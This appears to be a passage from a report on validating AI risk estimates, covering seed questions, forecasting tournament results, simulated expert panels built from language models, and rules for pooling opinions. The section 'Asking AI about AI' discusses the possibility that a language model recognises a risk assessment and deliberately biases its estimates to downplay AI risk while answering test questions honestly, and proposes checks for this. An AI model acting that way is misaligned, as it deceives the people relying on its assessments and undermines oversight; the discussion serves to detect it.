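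Adding seed questions doesn't help if they test the wrong knowledge. In a study of space debris, the seed questions were about how many tracked pieces entered orbit in particular years between 1961 and 1986. The experts had no year-by-year knowledge and assumed steady growth, but the real numbers varied almost at random. Cooke and Goossens call the choice of seeds unsuccessful. A good calibration score can also mislead. Options traders in Amsterdam gave very well-calibrated forecasts of the next morning's opening price on the stock exchange, but predicted it no better than a historical average did. They knew how much prices usually move, which is enough for a high calibration score.

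### When one expert takes all the weight

A single expert received all the weight in 15 of the 45 older panels and in 13 or 15 of the 33 later studies, depending on the version of the method. Clients who have paid for a panel of ten experts often find this hard to accept.

Cooke and Goossens reply that experts with zero weight still contribute. An expert may get no weight because a better-scoring colleague has already supplied the same information. These experts' answers still help set the range for each question, and they let the analyst check how the result would change if the top-weighted expert were removed. Some evidence also supports Cooke and Goossens's position. In the 49 studies, performance weights scored 2.0 times as high as equal weights on held-back seed questions when one expert received all the weight, and 1.4 times as high when several experts shared it.

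That reply is about average performance over many studies. It helps less in a single study where the top two experts are nearly tied on the seed questions but far apart on the target question. Giving one of them all the weight then hides a disagreement that the people using the result need to know about. A validator can ask for the target estimate under each plausible cut-off and under equal weights. Cooke and Goossens don't object to a client choosing equal weights, as long as that combination's calibration score is acceptable.

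### The dispute over leaving seeds out

Researchers outside Delft were the first to raise serious doubts about whether the advantage holds on new questions. In 2008 the decision analyst Robert Clemen tested the method by removing one seed question at a time, recalculating the weights without it, and scoring the experts' combined estimate on that question. Shi-Woei Lin and Chih-Hsing Cheng used the same approach.

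Cooke replies that this procedure is biased against performance weights. Suppose the true answers to ten seed questions fall 2, 4, 3 and 1 times in an expert's four intervals, so she scores 0.31. If one of the two questions where the truth fell below her 5% quantile is removed, her score on the other nine rises to 0.73. If one where the truth fell just below her median is removed instead, her score drops to about 0.27. Her weight on the removed question depends on her score on the other nine, so she gets the most influence on two of the questions she got wrong.

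The objection to Clemen's procedure is sound, but the test results are a better answer to him. Holding back a fifth of the seed questions should produce some of the same bias, and performance weights still did better in 42 of 49 studies.

The dispute is also partly about software. Cooke reports that Lin and Cheng's scores for many of the Delft studies bear little resemblance to the published ones, and that he couldn't identify six of the 28 studies they used. He also says that a 2011 comparison by Franco Flandoli and colleagues chose the cut-off incorrectly. However, correcting the code didn't always favor Cooke's method. On a study of Vesuvius, with eight seeds for setting the weights and eight for testing, Flandoli's team found the two methods almost level, but with the corrected code equal weights scored clearly higher, at 0.38 to 0.23.

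Cooke took part in most of the large validation studies, which is a reason for some caution. But he and his colleagues have made much of the data public, and several critics have used it to rerun the comparisons.

In *Cooke's Classical Model*, a bachelor's thesis at Delft, de Nooy (2025) removed experts and seed questions one at a time from 49 studies and measured how much the calibration score of each combination changed. Panels with more experts gave more stable scores. More seed questions made some kinds of combination more stable but showed no clear trend for others. Performance weights with the best cut-off were among the more stable options, and equal weights were not. These results are compatible with the large swings in the ice-sheet study, because if two experts are equally well calibrated, all the weight can move from one to the other while the combination's calibration score hardly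 changes. The two experts may still give very different answers to the target question, so a stable score is only weak evidence that the number used in a risk model is stable.

### What the seeds have to be

The relevance of the seed questions matters more than the dispute over weights, because cross-validation between seeds cannot test whether experts' performance on seeds predicts their performance on the target questions. Colson and Cooke report that researchers later observed the target quantities in only two of the 45 older studies and in none of the 33 newer ones. General-knowledge questions are unsuitable as seeds because earlier work found that experts' scores on them did not predict their scores in their own field.

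Hanea and Nane prefer seed questions about future events in the same subject as the target questions. They accept past events in the same subject or future events in a neighbouring one, and recommend past events in a neighbouring subject only as a last resort. They also want seeds to have the same format as the targets, because an expert who does well at one kind of estimate may not do well at another.

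Cooke and Goossens consider a question suitable for expert judgment only if related measurements exist. For example, nobody measures how poisonous a new chemical is to humans, but an analyst can build seed questions from data on other species. If the analyst can't find seed questions that the study's users accept as relevant, Cooke and Goossens advise giving up on performance weights and aiming for something more modest, such as a fair record of what the experts in a field believe.

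## Can seed questions show whose AI catastrophe estimates to trust?

A validator who uses seed questions on an AI risk model has to assume that skill on the seeds carries over to questions about catastrophe. In *Building on Foundations* (2021), an interview, Cooke calls the claim that it doesn't a "bald assumption" and asks whether you would give equal weight on the targets to an expert who was accurate and informative on the seeds and one who was massively overconfident. Hardly anyone would, but the comparison applies only if the seeds have separated a good expert from a bad one. Seeds help much less when two groups score about the same on them and then differ by a factor of eight on the target, as happened in the largest forecasting tournament on existential risk.

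The classical model has no well-known use in AI risk, and none of the applications Cooke lists in the interview concerns AI. SaferAI's risk models would be a natural place to try it, but SaferAI gives all its experts the same weight.

### Seeds for a blackout model

Suppose a risk model covers criminals who use AI to cut off a power utility's customers. Its target questions include how many groups try each year, how likely a group is to reach the utility's control network, and how much AI raises that chance. An analyst could write seeds like these:

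| Seed question | What it tests | How close it is to the targets |
|---|---|---|
| What will be the best AI score on a particular hacking benchmark on 30 June 2027? | Knowledge of AI progress | Far: it covers capability only |
| How many ransomware incidents at energy companies will a particular agency report for the first half of 2027? | Knowledge of what attackers do now | Middling: the right field, but common events, often with no record of whether AI played a part |
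| In what share of last year's practice attacks did a security firm's staff reach a utility's control network? | Knowledge of defences | Close for one step, without AI |
| In a finished but unpublished trial, how much did access to AI raise the share of people who broke into a test network? | Knowledge of uplift | Closest |

The trial is the best seed because it has the same form as an uplift question and the experts can't look up the answer. Its organisers would have to give the analyst the result in confidence, and nobody who worked on it could join the panel. But the participants would be volunteers with a few hours to spend and no fear of arrest, so an expert could predict their results well and still misjudge a criminal group.

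There would also be too few such trials. Hanea and Nane recommend at least fifteen seeds, but an analyst would be lucky to find three suitable trials. Most of the other seeds would be benchmark scores and incident counts, so an expert's score would largely measure how closely she follows AI news and crime statistics.

Experts also tend to get benchmark seeds all right or all wrong together, but the calibration score treats seeds as independent. If four benchmark seeds were independent, a well-calibrated expert would see all four true values land above her 95% quantiles about six times in a million. If all four depend on the general pace of AI progress, a single misjudgment could produce all four misses as often as one time in twenty. She would get the same very poor score in both cases.

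### What the tournament found

The best evidence on whether short-run accuracy helps show whose catastrophe estimates to trust comes from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) ran from June to October 2022. Its 169 participants were superforecasters and specialists in subjects such as AI, pandemics and nuclear war. The specialists' median probability of human extinction from AI by 2100 was 3%, about eight times the superforecasters' 0.38%. The specialists also had a higher median for extinction from any cause (6% against 1%), according to FRI's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*. Participants who gave high figures for AI also tended to give high figures for biological and nuclear risks. Some of the disagreement about AI may therefore come from different views of how dangerous the world is in general, which no seed question about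 AI would measure.

By 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk* reports how much probability each group had given to what actually happened on four questions about AI:

| Outcome | Specialists | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
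| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

Both groups expected slower progress, but the specialists gave each outcome between two and four times as much probability as the superforecasters did. Multiplying the four ratios gives odds of about 65 to 1 in the specialists' favour. This calculation again treats the questions as independent, but all four depended on how fast language models would improve. If they amount to one question, the odds are closer to 3 to 1.

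The superforecasters did better on climate technology. In 2024 hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost \$7.50 per kilogram, against median forecasts of \$4.50 from superforecasters and \$3.50 from specialists. Machines that take carbon dioxide out of the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and the specialists 0.60 million. The specialists had expected more progress than the superforecasters in both fields, which was right for AI and wrong for climate technology. A validator would therefore prefer the specialists if all the seeds were about AI, but the superforecasters if they were all about climate technology.

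Across all the resolved questions, the most and least accurate groups of participants were only 0.18 standard deviations apart, a difference that was not statistically significant. Members of the public were far less accurate, scoring 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, so the questions could at least identify people who didn't belong on the panel. But individual participants failed to beat two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other extending the current trend. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. There was weak evidence that this median beat the no-change rule, and no evidence that it beat the trend rule.

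The Forecasting Research Institute also compared participants' short-run accuracy with their estimates of long-run risk. The correlations were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. The institute concludes that short-run accuracy has so far provided limited evidence about whose long-run estimates are most credible.

This suggests that weighting forecasters by accuracy would be of little use here. Accurate and inaccurate forecasters gave similar long-run estimates on average, so moderate weights would barely change the tournament's estimate. Keeping only the top one or two forecasters could change it a lot, but the direction would depend on who happened to come first. The finding doesn't refute the transfer assumption, because nobody knows which of the long-run estimates are right.

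The accuracy scores may also have been too noisy to show a real relationship between skill and risk estimates. With 169 people, a correlation below about 0.15 would not be statistically significant. If luck accounted for three-quarters of the variation in accuracy scores, a true correlation of 0.3 would show up as only 0.15.

More seed questions would reduce the noise, but the two sides would have to disagree on them, because no scoring method can separate forecasters who give the same answers. A passage from the tournament report, quoted in a comment on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement, describes surprisingly high agreement on 45 shorter-run indicators between the participants most and least worried about AI.

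Karger and colleagues found that strong believers in AI risk made extreme long-range forecasts but not extreme short-range ones. They suggest that people look for evidence that confirms their views when results are unlikely to embarrass them. That may be part of the explanation, but someone who expects the danger to come from AI systems that don't exist yet should also make ordinary short-range forecasts. The pattern therefore doesn't show that the worried participants were reasoning badly.

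As a substitute for scoring forecasts against outcomes, FRI scored participants on how well they predicted one another's forecasts. Those who did best gave lower estimates of catastrophe and extinction from every source, while strong believers in AI risk overestimated how worried the others were about AI. A validator should be wary of using this score as a measure of skill, because members of a close-knit group can be good at predicting what other people think without knowing much about AI.

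More tournament questions resolve in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and specialists 9%. The answers will help show whether people who were accurate over two or three years are also accurate over eight.

### The expert panel's forecasts so far

Validators can get more seed questions before 2030. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes how FRI collects monthly forecasts from the 339 experts on its LEAP panel. The questions are precise enough for events to prove the answers wrong. LEAP also includes superforecasters and members of the public, and some of its forecasts about AI capability already look too low.

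In late 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) asked experts about the hard section of LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of difficult programming problems. The median expert predicted that the best AI system would solve 14% of them in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. FRI's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed, about five years earlier than the median expert had predicted.

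This result is weaker evidence than it seems. A reader pointed out that the section had only 15 problems, so GPT-5.2 had solved five where the forecast implied about two. A system with a 14% chance on each problem would solve five or more about one time in twenty, and the question asked about the best score of any system, which makes a lucky high score more likely. The experts probably did underestimate progress, but a single seed question like this shouldn't change any expert's weight much.

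METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures an 80% time horizon, which is the length of software task, in hours of skilled human work, that an AI system completes four times out of five. When the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) opened a survey on 20 April 2026, the record was 1.5 hours. The median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year and the median superforecaster 3.5. FRI's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that on 8 May METR published a figure of 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. In 18 days the record had risen by more than four-fifths of the increase the median expert expected by the end of the year. That forecast could still prove right, but only if the record rose by no more than about 0.3 hours in the rest of the year.

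The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* describes a 2025 survey in which the combined forecast was about right on benchmarks, too low on revenue growth and too high on public attention to AI. The same forecasters would therefore have looked more accurate if scored on benchmarks alone than if scored on revenue.

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) hopes to identify the panellists who were most accurate on questions like the coding one and see what they believe about other topics. This applies the transfer assumption, and FRI now has suitable data. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports that a later survey asked LEAP about a catastrophe directly caused by AI that kills more than 10% of the world's population, a smaller AI harm event, and financial losses from cybercrime. The cybercrime question would make the best seed of these because it concerns harm and will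 have an answer fairly soon.

### Wrong about capability, wrong about harm?

An expert who underestimated AI's progress may or may not have underestimated its dangers. If a catastrophe requires highly capable AI, then

P(catastrophe) = P(capable AI arrives in time) × P(catastrophe if it does)

Suppose an expert gives the first factor, the arrival of capable AI, a probability of 25% and the second factor 2%, for a combined estimate of 0.5%. If surprising benchmark results convince her that capable AI is certain to arrive, the first factor rises to 100% and her combined estimate rises to 2%. It can't go higher unless she also raises the second factor, which is a judgment about attackers, defenders, governments and the AI systems' own behaviour. Benchmark scores provide little evidence about that factor.

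The same reasoning limits how much of the tournament's eightfold gap could come from disagreement about capability. Raising the first factor alone could bring the superforecasters' 0.38% up to 3% only if they had given capable AI less than about a 13% chance of arriving in time.

In a survey after the tournament, the superforecasters who replied gave a median of 0.225% for extinction from AI by 2100. When asked to assume that artificial general intelligence arrives by 2070, their median for extinction by 2100 was 1%. The AI specialists' median rose from 2% to 6%. The ratio of the specialists' median to the superforecasters' fell from about nine to six, so most of the disagreement was apparently about what happens after such AI arrives. The comparison is loose because fewer than 25 specialists answered and the second question covered extinction from any cause.

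The two kinds of error can still have a common cause. An expert who thinks AI is mostly hype may underestimate both its test scores and its usefulness to criminals. Faster progress than expected also leaves defenders less time to prepare, which is a reason to raise the second factor. But an expert who underestimated how much AI helps attackers may also have underestimated how much it helps defenders.

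LEAP's panellists seem to treat impact and harm as separate questions. Between mid-2025 and spring 2026, their average forecast of AI's importance by 2040 rose from 7.50 to 7.89 among superforecasters and from 7.86 to 8.06 among experts, on a scale where electricity is at level 8 and agriculture at level 9. Yet the Forecasting Research Institute reports that in the second survey 69.8% of superforecasters and 57.5% of experts expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years. A validator who finds that an expert's capability forecast was too low should ask her to reconsider her harm estimate and explain her answer. Scaling up the estimate without asking her would assume a link between the two errors, which nobody has measured.

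### Three thousand trials

Even seeds about harm would not test the very small probabilities in a catastrophe model. If an event has probability p in each of n independent trials, the chance that it never happens is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on p after n trials without an event is the value that makes this chance 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. After ten trials without an event, the exact bound is still 26%. To support a claim of "below 1 in 1,000", a validator needs about 3,000 trials without an event. The same arithmetic produced the long waits for quiet years in the toy model.

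A good expert could easily fail such a test. If the true rate is 1 in 1,000, the chance of seeing no event in 3,000 trials is 5%. The true rate would have to be about 1 in 60,000 for the chance of passing to reach 95%.

Testing a larger probability takes fewer trials. About a hundred trials without an extinction would be enough to reject the specialists' 3% estimate for extinction from AI. But there is only one world, and each trial would need a separate one going through the same century.

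A short list of seed questions about rare events also does little to distinguish between experts. Suppose one expert gives each of ten unlikely events a probability of 1 in 100, another gives each 1 in 10,000, and none of them happens. If the events are independent, the first expert's probabilities imply a 90% chance of this result and the second's imply 99.9%. The result therefore favours the second expert by a factor of only 1.1, although their probabilities for each event differ by a factor of 100. The Forecasting Research Institute notes that the simple rules did well in the tournament partly because many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen.

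Giving good quantiles for ordinary quantities doesn't show that an expert can estimate tiny probabilities, either. Suppose experts G and H give identical 5%, 50% and 95% quantiles for the damage from a cyberattack, with a median of \$10 million and a 95% quantile of \$100 million. G thinks each tenfold increase in damage is ten times less likely. H thinks the logarithm of the damage follows a bell curve.

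| Probability that damage exceeds | Expert G | Expert H |
|---|---|---|
| \$10 million | 50% | 50% |
| \$100 million | 5% | 5% |
| \$1 billion | 0.5% | 0.05% |
| \$10 billion | 0.05% | 0.00004% |

If their three quantiles also match on every seed, G and H get the same calibration score, information score and weight, even though their probabilities of a \$10 billion loss differ by a factor of more than a thousand.

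Research on forecasting offers little help in choosing between G and H. In a comment on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement, an employee of the institute, writing in a personal capacity, called the forecasting of low probabilities "very little studied". Karger and colleagues also acknowledge limits on what even skilled forecasters can do with rare or unprecedented events. A validator could ask G and H for their 99.9% quantiles, which would at least make the disagreement explicit. G's would be \$5 billion and H's about \$760 million. To support either one's claim that no more than one attack in a thousand causes a loss above their figure, the validator would need about 3,000 attacks with no loss above it.

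## Can language models replace or check an expert panel?

SaferAI used simulated experts for eight of its nine risk models, meaning a language model that answers a panel's questions as several invented specialists. If this worked, it would remove the worst bottleneck in AI risk modelling, and a validator could use it to challenge a human panel's numbers without recruiting a second panel.

### How a simulated panel works

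An analyst writes a short description of each invented expert, such as a malware analyst at an antivirus laboratory or a former intelligence officer who tracks criminal groups. The language model gets one description at a time, along with the question and the evidence a human expert would see. SaferAI's prompts also required Claude Sonnet 4.5 to break the benchmark task into steps, assess how hard they were, make a first estimate of uplift, work out what its range implied, and then give a final estimate.

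*Scalable Delphi* (Lorenz and Fritz, 2026) automates the whole Delphi procedure. Five simulated experts answer in two rounds, and between rounds a language model writes an anonymous summary of the first. The panel's estimate is the average of the second-round answers. In a later version, Lorenz and Fritz report repeating SaferAI's ransomware study in about eleven minutes, for \$11 with OpenAI's GPT-5.1 and \$76 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1. The human version takes weeks or months. Fritz also co-wrote SaferAI's paper on the nine models, so the two projects are not fully independent.

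### Tests without outcomes

Lorenz and Fritz accept that they can't show the estimates are right, so they look for ways a panel could fail. They require a panel to be calibrated on similar questions with known answers. Its estimates must also improve when it gets relevant information and get worse when that information is removed. Failing either test disqualifies the panel. Agreement with human experts and sensible written reasons count only as supporting evidence.

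The calibration test used the success rates of AI systems on three hacking benchmarks: Cybench, BountyBench and CyberGym, which has 1,507 real software flaws. The panel was given descriptions of the AI systems and all but one of the results, and estimated the missing one. The correlation between estimated and true rates ranged from 0.87 to 0.95.

A high correlation doesn't guarantee calibration, because a panel that doubled every true rate would still have a correlation of 1. The size of the errors is more informative. On Cybench, Lorenz and Fritz later reported low average errors of 4.5 percentage points for GPT-5.1 and 4.9 for Opus 4.1. The simulated experts were worse at judging their own uncertainty. Across the tests, their stated ranges contained the true rate in only 39% to 80% of cases.

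One of the comparisons is also too easy. On Cybench and CyberGym, the panel was compared with a rule that predicts each system's score by averaging the other systems' scores. This rule always has a correlation of −1 with the actual scores, because leaving out a higher score lowers the average of the rest. If three systems score 10%, 20% and 60%, the rule predicts 40%, 35% and 15%. BountyBench had a fairer baseline, the average score for each type of task, which reached 0.79 against the panels' 0.92 and 0.94.

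The panels did respond to evidence. When Lorenz and Fritz removed the names and descriptions of the benchmark and the AI systems, the correlation on Cybench fell from above 0.85 to around zero or below. They also checked whether the language models had memorised published scores by asking for the Cybench scores without providing any other results. GPT-5.1 was off by 18.9 points on average and Opus 4.1 by 13.4, so memory alone can't explain the small errors.

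But these seed questions are about AI capability, so a panel can do well on them and still be badly wrong about how many criminals would use an AI system. Lorenz and Fritz acknowledge this limitation and suggest reducing it by running controlled attack exercises or comparing estimates with later incidents.

### Closer than two human panels

Lorenz and Fritz then gave their simulated panels the malware questions that Murray and colleagues had used in SaferAI's pilot. The pilot's two human groups had differed by 16.6 percentage points on average. The GPT-5.1 panel differed from the higher group by 5.0 points, and the Opus 4.1 panel, which tended to give higher estimates, differed from it by 12.8 points.

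So one simulated panel was closer to one of the human groups than the two human groups were to each other, but this test is easy to pass. On the harder tasks, the human groups had only three and two members. Any set of answers between the two groups would also have passed, and the exact midpoint would have been 8.3 points from each. Because the two human groups were 16.6 points apart, the GPT-5.1 panel must also have been at least 11.6 points from the lower group. GPT-5.1 came close to the group that expected puzzle-solving AI to help criminals a great deal, but a validator can't infer from this which group was right.

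### Where SaferAI's two panels disagreed

SaferAI compared its simulated experts with its nine human experts on ransomware against small and medium firms. According to *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, the simulated probability estimates were within 6% of the human ones on average and never differed by more than 15%. For quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage per attack, the simulated estimates were often lower, by up to 70%.

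The good agreement on probabilities doesn't make up for this, because the risk model multiplies the quantities together. If the number of attackers, the attempts each one makes and the damage per attack were all 50% too low, the total would be an eighth of what it should be. If all three were 70% too low, it would be about a thirty-seventh. Gaps like these can explain why the human panel's increases in total risk were in some cases more than ten times as large.

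The simulated experts' estimates also varied less than the human experts' did. SaferAI says this could be because they genuinely agreed or because the five roles were too similar. The simulated experts sometimes gave a lower uplift for a harder task. SaferAI suggests that the language model may have responded to how relevant each task was, or ranked the tasks' difficulty better than SaferAI had.

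The difference in the tails is more worrying for a catastrophe model. The human experts' distribution of total risk developed a longer tail as the assumed AI system became more capable, which is reasonable because nobody had yet seen such a system. The simulated experts' distribution showed no such pattern, so they were about as sure about unfamiliar AI systems as about existing ones.

SaferAI found in earlier experiments, reported in a companion paper by Quarks and colleagues (2025), that simulated estimates resembled those of the more conservative human experts. SaferAI therefore warns that its simulated totals may be too low. Jackson and colleagues conclude that the companion paper shows the estimates are coherent and point in a plausible direction, but that nobody has yet shown they are accurate.

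It would be tempting to correct for this by scaling up the simulated estimates, but the direction of the error depends on the language model. When Lorenz and Fritz repeated the ransomware study, these were the panels' final median answers for an AI system that can solve the hardest benchmark task:

| | Baseline | GPT-5.1 | Opus 4.1 | Human experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal groups | 10 | 27 | 175 | 30 |
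| Attempts per group per year | 200 | 310 | 900 | 400 |
| Product of the two | 2,000 | 8,370 | 157,500 | 12,000 |

GPT-5.1's answers imply somewhat fewer attacks than the human experts' answers, while Opus 4.1's imply about thirteen times as many as the experts'. A developer's estimate of the number of attacks would therefore differ by a factor of 19 depending on which of these models it used, before accounting for whether the attacks would succeed.

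### Filling in numbers or finding faults

These results matter differently depending on how a simulated panel is used. If its answers go into the risk model, its errors do too. A validator can instead run it alongside a human panel, keep its answers out of the risk model, and use large disagreements only to decide which estimates to examine.

The rerun of the ransomware study produced a good example of the second use. In the experts' worksheet, SaferAI stated that 30% of victims pay a ransom, averaging \$550,000, and then asked for the average ransom across all successful attacks. Taken literally, that includes victims who pay nothing, so the starting figure would be 0.3 × \$550,000, or \$165,000. SaferAI meant the average among victims who pay, and the human experts answered on that basis. But in each simulated panel, four of the five experts started from about \$165,000. When Lorenz and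 Fritz reworded the question, every simulated expert started within 6% of \$550,000.

The human panel alone would not have revealed this problem, because its members all read the question the same way. A validator who saw the threefold gap could have found and corrected the ambiguity in the worksheet without trusting the language model's judgment about ransoms. The ambiguity may also have affected SaferAI's own comparison, since \$165,000 is exactly 70% below \$550,000, and 70% was the largest gap SaferAI reported. This could be a coincidence, because SaferAI used a different language model and different prompts. SaferAI could check by rerunning its simulated panel with the clearer wording.

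The cause of a disagreement isn't always so easy to find. Both language models listed the same limits on the number of criminal groups, such as law enforcement and a saturated market, but their answers differed by a factor of 6.5. The \$165,000 figure was missing from Opus 4.1's written reasons for its ransom estimates and appeared only in the longer reasoning that the model produced before its answer. A validator should therefore ask for that longer reasoning too.

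A simulated panel also allows experiments that would exhaust human experts. An analyst can remove one piece of evidence at a time, or ask the same question with a different baseline, and the language model won't remember its earlier answers. Lorenz and Fritz used GPT-5.1 to repeat a 2019 study of how much melting ice sheets will raise the sea level. When they added measurements made after 2018, the median estimates fell by about 20%, though they don't claim this was the right amount. Such experiments show how the language model responds. If its answers move towards whatever baseline it is given, a validator has a reason to test the human experts for anchoring, but no proof that they were anchored.

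### Five roles, one language model

Averaging several experts helps because their individual errors partly cancel out. Simulated experts have all learned from the same training data, so they will tend to make the same errors. If n experts are equally accurate and the correlation between the errors of any two is ρ, their average is as accurate as that of

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent experts. With five simulated experts and a correlation of 0.8, this comes to about 1.2. A hundred simulated experts would raise it only to 1.25. The 0.8 is an assumption, but there is some evidence that the roles add little variety. When Lorenz and Fritz replaced all five specialists with identical superforecasters, the panels' estimates for the pilot's questions moved by only 3.0 points on average with GPT-5.1 and 1.9 with Opus 4.1. Changing the language model made a difference of at least 7.8 points, since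 one panel was 5.0 points from the higher human group and the other 12.8. A validator who wants a second opinion should therefore use a second language model before inventing more experts.

Discussion between simulated experts can make this worse. In the first round of the ransom question, one Opus 4.1 expert gave the intended kind of answer, \$575,000. After seeing a summary in which the other estimates were much lower, it cut its own to \$275,000, saying it was an outlier. This brought the panel closer to agreement but moved it further from the intended reading. Validators should look at the first-round answers, as they would with a human panel.

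Human and simulated experts aren't independent of each other either. Language models learn from the threat reports and academic papers that human experts write and read. If those sources all overestimate how often victims pay, both panels may too. So the validator learns much less when the two panels agree than when people with separate evidence agree. Jackson and colleagues also point out that the human estimates are uncertain, so a simulated panel could match them perfectly and still be wrong.

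### Asking AI about AI

Jackson and colleagues also object that the systems making the estimates are built in the same way as the systems whose risk they estimate, a problem they call epistemic circularity. They worry that more capable systems may recognise a risk assessment and give biased answers.

Some of the circularity comes from missing knowledge. GPT-5.1's training data end in September 2024, so it has little information about what later AI systems can do or how criminals use them. The analyst can fix this by adding newer evidence to the prompt.

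Deliberate bias would be harder to deal with. Neither SaferAI nor Lorenz and Fritz report signs of it, and Opus 4.1's very high estimates would be surprising from a system trying to make AI look safe. But low estimates like those from SaferAI's simulated experts would look the same whether they came from caution, a misread question or an attempt to play down the risk. A validator could ask the same question about AI systems from different developers, changing only the names, and check whether the language model gives lower estimates for its own developer's products. Seed questions would help less, because a system that recognised them could, like a human expert, answer them honestly and still bias its other answers.

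The objection is strongest when a developer uses its own AI system to produce the estimates that determine whether it may release that system or a similar one. Jackson and colleagues expect policymakers to be more sceptical of simulated estimates than of human ones even if the two are equally accurate, and here they would have good reason. The objection is much weaker when a validator uses the system to look for faults, because a person can then read the worksheet and confirm that the question was ambiguous.

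## How much does the result depend on how opinions are combined?

Analysts usually have to combine a panel's answers into a single figure, whether the panel consists of people or simulated experts. This step, called pooling, adds no evidence about AI, but in the toy model the choice of pooling rule can change the result by a factor of twelve.

Experts A, B and C expect 0.2, 0.01 and 0.0001 successful attacks a year. Five common rules combine their answers as follows:

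| Pooling rule | Successes per year | One success every |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean of the experts' totals | 0.070 | 14 years |
| Arithmetic mean of each step, then multiply | 0.024 | 42 years |
| Median of the totals | 0.010 | 100 years |
| Geometric mean of odds | 0.0059 | 170 years |
| Geometric mean of probabilities | 0.0058 | 170 years |

The geometric mean of n numbers is the nth root of their product. Analysts often take the geometric mean of the odds, p/(1 − p), and then convert the result back to a probability. Using odds instead of probabilities makes almost no difference in the toy model, where each attempt has a small chance of success, but it matters for larger probabilities. If two experts give an event probabilities of 90% and 10%, the geometric mean is 30%. The geometric mean for the event *not* happening is also 30%, so the two results add up to 60% instead of 100%.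 Averaging the odds gives 50% for each.

### What each rule assumes

An analyst who takes the arithmetic mean in effect assumes that one of the experts is right and that each is equally likely to be. The most worried expert's answer then largely determines the mean, as A's does in the toy model. If C lowered her answer by a factor of 1,000, the arithmetic mean would fall by less than 0.1%, but the geometric mean would fall by a factor of ten. If she called success impossible, the geometric mean would be zero whatever A and B thought. The median doesn't depend on how extreme the highest and lowest answers are, so it would still be 0.01 even if A were certain that all ten attempts would succeed.

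A principled argument for the geometric mean of odds is that it gives the same result whether the analyst pools opinions before or after updating on new evidence. Suppose two experts give a catastrophe probabilities of 1% and 50%. Both then see evidence that is ten times as likely if the catastrophe is coming as if it isn't, and their probabilities rise to about 9% and 91%. The geometric mean of odds gives about 50% in either order. The arithmetic mean gives about 50% if the analyst pools after the update, but 77% if the analyst pools before it. To get 77% when pooling after the update, the analyst would also have to give more weight to the second expert, whose view made the evidence more likely.

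But if the geometric mean of odds is used to combine estimates for each risk separately, the results may not add up to the total the experts agree on. Suppose a cyber catastrophe and a biological one can't both happen. One expert gives the cyber catastrophe 1% and the biological one 9%, and another gives the reverse, so both put the total at 10%. The geometric mean of odds gives each catastrophe about 3.06%, for a total of about 6.1%. The arithmetic mean gives each 5%, which keeps the total at 10%.

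If the experts give ranges, analysts can also average their quantiles. Suppose one expert's 5%, 50% and 95% quantiles for the damage from an attack are \$10 million, \$20 million and \$30 million, and another's are \$110 million, \$120 million and \$130 million. Averaging them gives a 90% range of \$60 million to \$80 million, but both experts think the damage is very unlikely to fall in that range. Averaging the two distributions instead gives a range from a little over \$10 million to a little under \$130 million. The two methods always give the same mean, but averaging quantiles hides how far apart the experts' estimates are, so it is a poor choice when that disagreement is the panel's main finding.

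### Averaging before or after multiplying

The second row of the table uses the same answers as the first. The analyst averages the three experts' probabilities for each step, which gives 0.27, 0.17 and 0.052, then multiplies these averages together and by ten attempts a year. The result is about a third of the mean of the experts' own totals.

The results differ because averaging each step first mixes different experts' answers. With three experts and three steps, there are 27 ways to choose one answer per step, such as A's for the first, C's for the second and B's for the third. Multiplying the averages gives the average of all 27 products, but only three of those combinations use one expert's answers throughout. A is the most worried about every step, and her full set of answers gets a weight of 1/27, instead of the 1/3 it would get if each expert's answers were multiplied together before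 averaging.

Averaging the experts' estimates for each step before multiplying can also raise the result. Suppose an attack has two steps, and one expert gives them success probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, while another gives them 0.1 and 0.9. Both experts' estimates imply a probability of 0.09 for the whole attack. Averaging first gives 0.5 for each step and 0.25 for the attack, nearly three times the figure both experts reached.

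SaferAI's simulation avoids the problem because each draw uses one expert's answers throughout. In the toy model, draws made this way have a mean of 0.070 and a median of 0.010, so a developer could report either figure from a single simulation.

Mixing experts' estimates makes sense when the experts know different things. If a malware analyst understands only the first step and a power engineer only the last, the modeller should take the estimate for each step from the person who knows it. If all three experts answered every step, a validator should ask for a separate total for each expert.

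### The Livermore and EPRI studies

Regulators learned from a dispute about earthquakes how much the treatment of disagreement can matter. In 1989 two large studies estimated how often strong shaking would occur at nuclear power plants in the United States east of the Rocky Mountains. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory covered 69 sites for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, and the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), the power industry's research body, covered most of the same sites. Both produced hazard curves, which show the yearly probability that shaking will exceed each level.

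*Recommendations for Probabilistic Seismic Hazard Analysis* (Budnitz, Apostolakis and colleagues, 1997) reports that the two studies' mean curves differed significantly at most sites, while their median curves differed much less. The gap caused "considerable consternation" because it had consequences for policy.

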